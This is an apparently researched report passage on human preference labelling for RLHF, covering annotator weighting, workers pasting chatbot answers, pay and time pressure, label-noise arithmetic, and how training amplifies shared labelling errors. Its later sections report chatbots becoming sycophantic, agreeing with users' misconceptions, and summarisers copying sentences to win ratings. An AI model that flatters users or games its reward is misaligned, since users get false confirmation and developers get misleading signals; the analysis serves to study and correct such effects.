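5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

The table shows the estimated chance that the majority is right.

| Votes | Pairs | First round | Second round | Final |
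|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Ben is outvoted | 4 | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Cal is outvoted | 4 | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| Ana is outvoted | 2 | 64% | 55% | 28% |

Ana's final accuracy is 95%, and Ben's and Cal's are each 72%. On the two pairs where Ben and Cal outvoted Ana, the algorithm now rates her choice as the more likely answer. It does so because Ben and Cal each agree with Ana on 14 pairs but with each other on only 12, which suggests that she is the most reliable of the three.

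When the labels have fixed meanings, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the full algorithm estimates how common each label is and how often each worker mislabels responses of each type. A worker who flags almost everything as harmful has a high error rate on harmless responses, so the algorithm gives that worker's flags little weight.

With so few items, a change on one pair can alter the result. If Ben and Cal had outvoted Ana on one of the 10 pairs where all three agreed, her estimated accuracy would have been 84%, and the majority would have won on every pair. Real projects need many shared items per worker, and the algorithm does not work on a dataset with only one label per item.

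Shared errors are more dangerous, because the algorithm can give the most weight to the people who make them. Suppose Ana is right on all 20 pairs, but Ben and Cal both choose a longer, worse response on 5 of them. Each also makes 2 mistakes that the other doesn't, so their true accuracy is 65%. The algorithm would estimate Ben's and Cal's accuracy at 89% and Ana's at 69%. It would also give a 96% chance that Ben and Cal were right on the 5 pairs they both got wrong.

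The same thing happens when people disagree about taste. If most workers like detailed answers and a few like short ones, the few will appear inaccurate. The algorithm can also give misleading results when some items are much harder than others, since it assumes that a worker is equally accurate on all items with the same true label.

### Giving workers guidance and tools

Giving workers the information they lack can prevent some errors. To test how much this helps, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had annotators check existing preference labels under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of results. The table shows each model's average score on standard tests of reward models.

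| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No checking (starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Guidance on each comparison as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model wrote guidance for the annotators covering the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good response should do, and how to judge the particular pair of responses. Under the full procedure, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts. For code, they had an AI model run it and check whether it worked. They could consult AI models on other questions too, but they were not allowed to rely on AI completely and were responsible for the final choice.

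The 0.4-point gain may be due to chance. The same annotators worked on three different sets of comparisons, and reward models trained on those sets before the experiment already differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from guidance is also uncertain, but the 3.2-point gain is much larger than 0.6 points. If the annotators did the full procedure last, practice may have contributed.

Copying AI answers is unlikely to explain the whole gain. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had language models check the labels without people, and the reward model's score rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that people with good tools improved the labels more than the models of the time could alone. The experiment used older models than those available in late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

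Liu and colleagues at Skywork also found that removing suspect labels helped, whereas Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI found that it did not. This may be because they removed different kinds of labels. The OpenAI team dropped labels from unsure or less reliable workers, which were still mostly right. The Skywork team dropped labels that failed a check by people or AI models. When they reversed these labels and put them back, the reward model improved, as would happen if most of the labels had been wrong. Many of these labels originally came from AI models, so the result may not apply to crowd labels.

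### Workers who let an AI answer

Skywork's annotators used AI openly and under rules. Other workers paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own.

The often-quoted estimate that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI to write their answers comes from a small experiment. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers and received 46 distinct summaries. They trained a classifier on summaries from ChatGPT and on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) with a stricter cutoff. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the 46% estimate runs from 31% to 61%.

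In a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) used the same task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI. They then tried to discourage it among 720 more. The estimate was 28% with no restrictions and fell to 16% when they asked workers directly not to use AI and showed the text as an image that workers couldn't copy.

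Workers themselves reported less AI use. In 31 cases there was strong evidence of AI use, such as text pasted from the ChatGPT website, but only 11 of those workers admitted it.

The best recent measurements are about surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for AI agents, programs that complete a whole survey without a person, among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer elsewhere. Even the flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of modern AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific, which runs one of the platforms, paid for the study, and that outside researchers can't check its detection tool.

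People who use AI to help with their answers are probably much more common than fully automated respondents. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed AI use. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey admitted using AI to answer parts of it.

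None of these figures measures AI use in labelling. Choosing A or B takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers may have less reason to ask a chatbot. But comparing two long technical answers, or writing a reason for the choice, can be slow, and a chatbot does either in seconds.

#### How to detect copied labels

To detect workers who use AI to write text, researchers look for a typical AI style, very similar answers from different people, and suspiciously fast work. They can also record typing and pasting. Blocking paste makes copying harder but removes some of this evidence. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA's suppliers took several measures to stop annotators from using AI on its preference dataset, but they don't say how well the measures worked.

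To detect workers who get their labels from an AI model, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose having a model label the same items, then checking whether a worker's answers contain any information that the model's answers don't. This check doesn't rely on writing style, so it can be used when workers only choose between A and B.

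Suppose the AI model chooses A on 100 comparisons. Two careful workers each choose A on 80 of them, and they agree with each other on 90. If the developer pairs each of one worker's answers with the other's answer to a different comparison, the answers agree only 68% of the time. The 22-point difference shows that the two workers often depart from the AI's choice on the same comparisons, which is unlikely unless both read them. A worker who copied the AI would choose A on all 100 and agree with a careful worker 80% of the time either way, so the difference would be zero.

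An honest worker who happened to agree with the AI on everything would also score zero, so a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. The method also needs a model similar to the one the worker used. Zhang and colleagues tested it on simulated cheaters and concluded it can catch people who copy or guess on some items. People who do the task and then blend their own answers with the AI's are much harder to catch.

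#### How "human" labels come to copy a model

The copied answers aren't always worse. In the Prolific experiment, the summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the important keywords than the others, but they were also much more alike. For a developer who wants an independent human check on a model, this loss of independence can matter more than the quality of each answer.

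Showing workers labels suggested by an AI model can strongly influence which labels they choose. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), workers on Prolific read quotes from community discussions about COVID-19 and marked which themes each one contained. Five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. A majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could.

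GPT-4 looked far more accurate when it was scored against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers. Another model, Llama 3.1, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions instead. The conclusions about the public changed too. Unaided workers found the theme that people based vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while workers who saw GPT-4's labels found it in 19.

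The researchers showed the suggestions openly, so the experiment doesn't measure secret copying. Workers who use a chatbot to avoid the task would probably reject its answers even less often than these workers, who had the task in front of them and were free to reject the AI's answer. The workers who saw suggestions failed checks of basic understanding no more often than the others, so such checks would not have revealed the AI's influence.

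Copying also weakens the other quality controls. If 30% of workers copy their answers from the same model, at least two out of three randomly chosen workers will be copiers on about 22% of comparisons, and the majority vote on those comparisons will be the model's answer. The Dawid-Skene algorithm may also give copiers the highest weights because they agree with one another so often. If a developer then uses the labels to test a similar AI judge, the test will overstate how often the judge agrees with people, because some of the labels came from a model like it.

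It is still unclear which measures work best against current chatbots. *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) describes an ongoing trial with about 3,000 participants that compares technical barriers with moral appeals and penalties. The trial is due to finish at the end of December 2026.

### Pay, deadlines and unclear grading

Workers have more reason to rush, or to use AI, when they earn the same for a careful answer as for a quick one. James notes that a flat fee per item gives the lowest hourly pay to the slowest and most careful workers. OpenAI avoided this on its summary project by paying workers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed.

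Paying only for accepted work encourages workers to be careful if they know what the developer will accept, and to guess what the reviewer wants if they don't. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) included in-house annotators paid by the hour and outside annotators paid per accepted conversation. But the in-house group was also older and more experienced, so the study can't isolate the effect of pay.

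Higher pay doesn't always mean better work. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, and about half said that higher pay would make them try harder. But one said that very high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them. Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour and offering bonuses. In their survey, 73% of workers said bonuses would increase their effort, although some trusted only reputable employers to pay them.

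Time limits can make accurate work impossible. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025. About 69% had a target time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One former worker on the platform Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, workers who ran over lost all their pay for the task.

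Minimum times don't stop workers from rushing. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5% of workers said that when a task had a minimum time, they spent the extra minutes on other things. One worker on a forum described answering a survey with a warning that fast responses would be rejected, then making lunch before submitting it.

Unclear grading is another common complaint. In the union's survey, 86% said the standards they had to meet to keep their jobs were somewhat or very unclear. A worker who doesn't know why a label was rejected can't correct the mistake, and may start avoiding unusual answers even when they are right. More than 80% also said that at least once a month they had to do tasks without enough training.

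These surveys record what workers say about their conditions, and neither measured the accuracy of their labels. The union found its participants through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The evidence that time pressure and fatigue affect quality is stronger. James cites studies in which strict limits on viewing time reduced performance and long sessions without breaks made labels more variable.

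Distress could also shift labels in a consistent direction, for example if workers who see violent material all day begin to judge milder content differently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility but acknowledges there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI responses.

James recommends measuring how long workers take, using those times to set a fair hourly rate, and paying more for harder items. A developer can collect the times during the trial that tests the codebook, before anyone has a deadline to meet.

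## What random labelling errors cost in training

Some wrong labels get past any quality control. If they are random, a reward model can still learn the right preferences, but it needs more labels. The number it needs rises steeply once more than about a third of the labels are wrong.

### How random errors change the scores

Suppose people would prefer response A to response B with probability q if nobody made mistakes, and random slips then reverse a share e of the labels. A label favours A if the worker preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

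observed rate = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) give the same formula in *When Human Preferences Flip* but let e vary between comparisons. If q is 90% and e is 20%, the labels favour A only 74% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference means a score gap of about 2.2 and a 74% preference means 1.05, so the reward model learns about half the true gap but still ranks A above B.

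Random errors leave the ranking unchanged because they move every preference closer to 50% but not past it. If 20% of labels are wrong, each preference is 60% as far from 50% as it would be without errors. In general, an error rate of e multiplies that distance by 1 − 2e, which reaches zero when half the labels are wrong.

Random labelling errors pull a measured preference toward 50%, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. If workers who made no errors would choose one kind of answer 60% of the time, about 100 labels are enough to make the 10-point difference from 50% twice its standard error. With 30% errors, the rate falls to 54%, and the same certainty takes about 625 labels. The number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate.

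| Wrong labels | Observed rate when q is 90% | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 17% | 76% | 1.17 | 2.3× |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100× |

An error rate of 17% is what the 72% agreement in OpenAI's summary project would imply if errors were independent.

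Random errors also shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. When 20% of labels are wrong, the gap for a 60% preference falls from 0.41 to 0.24, while the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.6 to 1.35. The reward model can still score the better answer higher, but its scores distinguish less clearly between slight and huge improvements. Smaller gaps also give more relative weight to the RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model, so the chatbot changes less unless the developer lowers the penalty.

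### What the experiments found

Researchers usually test the effect of errors by reversing a fixed share of labels at random. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as a standard protocol. Shen, Sharma and Qin (*Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, 2024) and Wu (*Aligning to Illusions*, 2026) did this to public datasets and trained reward models on the altered data.

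In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They took the correct labels from a larger model, so they knew how many of the final labels were wrong. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) made errors more likely when two responses were close in quality. Xu and colleagues linked errors to features of the text, such as length.

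In the table, M and B stand for millions and billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Experiment | Model and data | Wrong labels added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 770M language model; Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness data | 5–50% | Ten more points of errors cost under 10 points of win rate below 30% errors, and 20 to 30 points above 40% |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward models of 350M to 7B; four public datasets | 30% in the main comparison | Models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy |
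| Sun and colleagues | Reward models built on six language models of 2B to 8B; Anthropic's data | 5–38% | Bradley-Terry training did best below 10% errors, and a classifier held up better above that |
| Wu | Reward models of 86M and 2B; Anthropic's data | 10–50% | The average score gap halved at 16% errors (smaller model) and 33% (larger) |
| Xu and colleagues | 1B language model trained with DPO; UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI | 10–40% | Accuracy fell from 68% to 62% at 10% errors and 52% at 40% |

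Gao and colleagues report how often the trained model beat the one they started from, and these win rates fit the formula well. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% less than doubles the number of labels needed, but raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples it. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% errors, but it won less than half with 50%, so training on pure noise made the model worse.

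Reward models look more robust to labelling errors partly because accuracy measures only which response scored higher, so it doesn't show when the gap between the scores shrinks. With 10% of labels wrong, Wu's smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Shen and colleagues found that errors moved their models' predictions towards 50%, as the formula predicts.

Reporting accuracy as a share of a model's best accuracy can also be misleading, because guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing achieves 71% of that. The lowest figure from Shen and colleagues, 79% for a 7B model on Anthropic's data, would then mean an accuracy of only 55%.

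The formula predicts that the gap will halve at 25% errors for weak preferences and at a lower error rate for strong ones, but with Wu's larger model it halved at 33%. The 33% figure may be imprecise because it comes from a curve fitted to five error levels, with three training runs each.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The advantage over random picks shrank as the error rate rose, and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model, including the one trained on pure noise, gave its picks higher scores when there were more responses to pick from. Rising reward scores are therefore not evidence that the labels were good.

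Random errors may also make a model rely more on superficial features. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% errors.

The classifier that Sun and colleagues tested ignores the pairing and predicts whether each response won its comparison. They argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, which may be easier than predicting how often people will choose each one. They trained every reward model in this test on 40,000 labels, so the 10% crossover may differ for larger or smaller datasets.

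Xu and colleagues found much larger losses at low error rates than Wu did, probably because their errors were concentrated. Their simulation reversed the labels of pairs with certain combinations of features, so similar comparisons tended to have the same error and averaging could not remove it. They had also filtered out pairs with similar quality scores, so the labels were cleaner before they added errors. Errors also reduced the accuracy of larger models. An 8B model's accuracy was 74% with 20% errors and 65% with 40%.

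In its developers' tests, a version of DPO that estimates each label's chance of being wrong was still 71% accurate when 40% of the labels were wrong. It based these estimates only on length, although other features also affected the simulated errors. Real errors may depend on things that are harder to measure.

"Noise" also means different things in different experiments. Shen and colleagues reversed labels, but they note that tests of image classifiers replace labels with random ones. With two options, about half of random labels are right by luck, so replacing half the labels would be like reversing about 25% of them.

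### Why real errors can do more damage

Reversing labels in a real dataset adds errors to those already there. If 20% of the labels were wrong to begin with, reversing a random 30% makes 38% wrong. The experiment then measures the effect of raising the error rate from 20% to 38%, but not the effect of the original 20%. Wrong labels in the test set also make the fall in accuracy look smaller. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a true 10-point fall will look like a 6-point fall.

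Real errors also cluster on hard comparisons. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong overall, but workers guess at random on the hardest fifth of comparisons and are wrong on only 12.5% of the rest. The easier comparisons then need 1.8 times as many labels as they would without errors, compared with 2.8 times if the errors were spread evenly. But the model can't learn anything about the hard comparisons, however many labels are collected. This matters more as the chatbot improves, because more of its responses are then close in quality.

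Experiments have produced different results on how much it matters whether errors cluster on close pairs. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same rate of evenly spread errors. Their close-pair errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which shrank all the score gaps by the same factor and left the order intact. In Wu's experiment, reversing the hardest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, and workers who guess would get half of them right. Wu's result is therefore a better guide to the effect of workers consistently choosing the wrong response on hard pairs than to the effect of guessing.

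Human mistakes can also follow patterns that randomly reversed labels don't reproduce. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), AI agents learned video games from either human labels or simulated ones based on the game's score. The results were similar in most games, but agents trained on human labels did clearly worse in three. The researchers found that people favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and that this preference trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

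Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that methods for handling wrong labels should allow the error rate to vary by item. They show that ordinary training pulls a model towards the wrong label in proportion to how often that label occurs on a given item, so the wrong label dominates where errors are common enough.

Their remedy uses optimal transport, a mathematical way of matching two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It matches labelled responses with the model's predictions, and the mismatch is larger when the texts differ in meaning or when the label and the predicted score disagree. Training then ignores a set share of the labels, those with the largest mismatch, which tend to clash with labels on similar texts. The method can fail when similar texts share the same error, and the researchers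 acknowledge that it could fail when errors look like a real pattern.

With 20% of labels reversed, the method cut the mean squared error of predictions on a safety dataset from 0.089 to 0.057. The reported tests reversed labels at fixed rates regardless of the text, so they don't show how well the method handles errors that cluster on hard items.

The paper also estimates that 39% of labels in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, a dataset based on Reddit, may be wrong. These figures are the shares flagged by Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that a model's predictions contradict, and are not checked error rates. Pan and colleagues also scored responses one at a time, as shown by their 321,600 items from Anthropic's dataset, exactly twice its 160,800 training comparisons. If a worker correctly chooses the better of two excellent answers, the other one counts as a bad response, and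 the program may flag it although the worker made no mistake. The program can also miss errors that many workers share, because the model will have learned them. For these reasons, neither figure should be used as e in the formula.

### Estimating the error rate

A better way to estimate e is to draw a random sample of comparisons and have experts label them again without seeing the workers' choices. If the experts disagree with a share d of the labels, and each expert is independently wrong with probability u, then

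1 − 2e = (1 − 2d) / (1 − 2u)

Two experts who label the same comparisons can supply the missing figure, because 1 − 2u = √(2 × their agreement − 1).

Suppose experts disagree with 30% of 400 labels and agree with each other 82% of the time. Then 1 − 2u is 0.8, where u is the experts' error rate, and 1 − 2e is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the workers' error rate e is 25%. The project needs about four times as many labels as it would without errors. The 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate d is about 26% to 35%, so the workers' error rate could be 20% to 31%, and the project could need 2.7 to 6.8 times as many labels. The true range is wider because the experts' agreement rate is also uncertain.

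In Wu's data, fifty Prolific workers judged pairs from the test set of Anthropic's dataset and matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If they were as accurate as the original workers and the two groups' errors were independent, each group was wrong about 33% of the time, and the multiple is roughly 8. Differences in taste would also lower agreement, so some of that 33% may not be error.

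Workers may be guessing on some comparisons even when their average error rate is much lower than guessing would produce. An error rate of 25% could mean 10% on an easy half of the data and 40% on a hard half, and the hard half would then need 25 times as many labels as it would if they had no errors. A developer can check for this by estimating e separately for different subjects, or for pairs with close and distant reward scores, and can also check which responses the experts' corrections favour. If most corrections change the preferred answer from the longer one to the shorter one, the errors aren't random and the formula doesn't apply.

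### Buying more labels or better ones

When errors are random, the value of a label is roughly proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the worker's error rate. A label from a worker who is wrong 25% of the time is worth 0.25 of a perfect label, and one from a worker who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 0.64. The more accurate worker's labels are therefore the better buy if they cost less than about 2.6 times as much.

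By the same calculation, majority voting can waste labels. If three workers are each wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is wrong about 16% of the time. That pooled label is worth 0.47, while three single labels on different comparisons are worth 0.75 in total. OpenAI's choice to collect one label for most comparisons therefore made sense for training data.

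On hard comparisons, better labels can be worth paying much more for. If crowd workers are wrong 45% of the time and experts 20%, one expert label is as useful for training as 36 crowd workers' labels.

Before buying more labels, a developer can estimate how much they would help by training on a quarter of the existing data, then half, then all of it. Shen and colleagues found that the gain from doubling a dataset varied widely and was smaller for larger models. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, more data sometimes made results worse, and training on 10,000 comparisons from one safety dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's. They also cite OpenAI's estimate that doubling its summary data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, cutting labelling errors from 25% to 10%, which is equivalent to about 1.4 doublings of the data, would raise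 accuracy by roughly 1.5 points.

If accuracy has stopped rising, more labels of the same kind probably won't help much, although errors in the test labels can also hide improvement. Keeping only the comparisons that people agree on doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tried this with crowd labels for simulated standing, walking and running, and it did not meaningfully improve the results. If experts relabel the hard comparisons instead, the model can still learn from them.

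## How training amplifies errors that workers share

Random errors make good and bad answers harder to tell apart, but errors that workers share can give the worse answer the higher score. More labels then only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. RLHF can also make the mistake far more common in the chatbot's answers than would be expected from the workers' choices.

### How a 55% preference becomes a 76% habit

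Suppose a user says something false, and the chatbot can either agree or correct the user. When workers compare the two answers, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

RLHF balances a high average score against a penalty for departing from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, in which β is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "is proportional to":

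new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time had odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Its new odds are 0.43 × 7.4 = 3.2, so it now agrees 3.2/4.2 = 76% of the time.

The table shows how often the same model would agree after training with other preferences and penalties.

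| Workers choose the agreeing answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 26% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 51% | 31% | 39% | 62% |
| 55% | 34% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 39% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The first row shows why developers want this effect. If workers lean slightly towards the correcting answer, training nearly eliminates the agreeing one.

The 76% illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any real chatbot. The calculation assumes that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, that the reward model reproduces the workers' choices exactly, and that training reaches the ideal result. In a test by Ziegler and colleagues with a known reward, training was still well short of the ideal after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. They used a β of 0.1 for news summaries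 and 0.03 for Reddit summaries, but they had rescaled their scores, so those values don't correspond exactly to the table's columns.

Training can amplify people's preferences even when no label is wrong. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like about equally. Ideal RLHF would pick one of them nearly all the time.

### When amplification happens

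In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) drop the assumption of equal scores. They start from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Workers' choices between two agreeing answers show which is better written, but only the mixed pairs can change the scores of agreeing answers relative to correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues measure the workers' lean by converting the choice rate for each mixed pair into log-odds and averaging the results. If the average is positive and the Bradley-Terry formula fits the workers' choices, agreeing answers get a higher average score, and a small amount of training makes agreement more common. If the formula fits only roughly, the lean must be large enough to outweigh the misfit for the same result to follow.

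A simple count of choices can wrongly suggest that agreement gets the higher average score. Suppose workers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because the correction is so good. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1, so correction gets the higher average score.

Under heavier training, meaning a smaller β, the highest-scoring answers matter most. Training amplifies agreement exactly when the average of exp(score/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose 30% of answers agree before training, and every correcting answer scores 0. Suppose also that nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1, while the other tenth are unusually persuasive and score 0.5. Agreeing answers then score slightly worse on average, and training with a β of 1 makes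 agreement very slightly rarer. With a β of 0.1, the persuasive answers dominate the average, and agreement rises from 30% to 87%.

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. In the 55% example, a model that started at 1% would rise to 7%, not 76%. Balancing the dataset between political sides would not help, because workers can favour agreement with users on both sides.

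Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on questions where agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

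This is good evidence that biased scores change behaviour in the predicted direction, though the result follows almost directly from how the scores were used. The experiment didn't trace the bias back to workers' labels, so only the theory supports that link.

The paper also conjectures that the bias is stronger when people label answers to their own questions, since those who hold a misconception may prefer answers that repeat it. Anthropic's workers judged replies to their own messages, while InstructGPT's labellers mostly judged replies to customers. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly.

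### What happened in early projects

Ziegler and colleagues trained models to write summaries, but the models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. The original model copied much less. For instance, the share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10% to 78% after training.

Workers preferred the copies to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, so the training succeeded by the project's own measure. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model for each source, and 26 of the copied Reddit summaries and 29 of the copied news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

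The researchers' first explanation is that the instructions told workers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. That doesn't explain why workers preferred copies to summaries written by people, so they also suspect that many workers looked for copied text because it was quick to check. In both explanations, the instructions and labels were at fault, and training amplified the error. When the researchers started RLHF from the model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries, the resulting model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time for Reddit posts and 30% for news, which fits the theory's point about the original model.

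Anthropic's workers also shared an error when they preferred answers with dead web links. Bai and colleagues had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking. Their paper doesn't report how often the trained chatbot invented links, so we can't tell from it whether training amplified the error.

The same project's reward model confidently scored misleading answers above honest admissions of ignorance, but the evidence that workers caused this is weaker. It happened in three comparisons on a test where the model was 86% accurate overall. In each, the honest answer was also unhelpful, so rewarding honesty conflicted with rewarding helpfulness. RLHF also improved the larger chatbots' results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so it did not make them less truthful on every measure.

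Bai and colleagues tested for some kinds of overtraining by splitting the labels in half, training a reward model on each half, and using one model to train the chatbot and the other to check it. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This check can expose quirks that come from only one half of the labels, but it can't expose errors that workers share, because both halves contain them.

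Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether workers favoured agreement in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although workers also favoured truthful answers. A single feature changed the chance that workers would choose a response by up to about 6 percentage points, so the 55% in the worked example is realistic. But the analysis doesn't separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones.

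Sharma and colleagues tested responses to 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without web access also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

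RLHF made the chatbot more likely to repeat a user's mistakes, but using the reward model to choose among up to 32 answers made it less likely to do so. The chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic before RLHF began, so human preferences were only part of the cause.

### Where the fault lies in newer systems

#### Length

Crowd workers in earlier experiments rated long answers highly even when they contained major errors, and older reward models show a similar bias. Newer ones can have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer with short and long versions of a right one. An older model favoured the long version. Several newer ones penalised it, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to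 remove the workers' preference for length, and this correction had apparently gone too far.

#### Style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons used to train popular reward models. When only one response used lists, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time; when only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote responses to change one feature and little else, and the reward models scored the version with lists higher 89.5% of the time.

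The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% need not mean that the reward model amplified the preference for lists. If two answers differ only in their use of lists, a reward model that has learned a 65.5% preference exactly will always score the one with lists higher. When people judged the same pairs, their preferences about lists mostly matched the reward models' scores.

Vagueness and jargon are clearer cases of a fault in the reward models, which disagreed with the majority of three human judges more than half the time on those pairs. The models may have learned from the training comparisons that jargon goes with good answers, but not that people dislike jargon when nothing else improves. But the training labels don't all come from people, so the fault can't be attributed to crowd workers.

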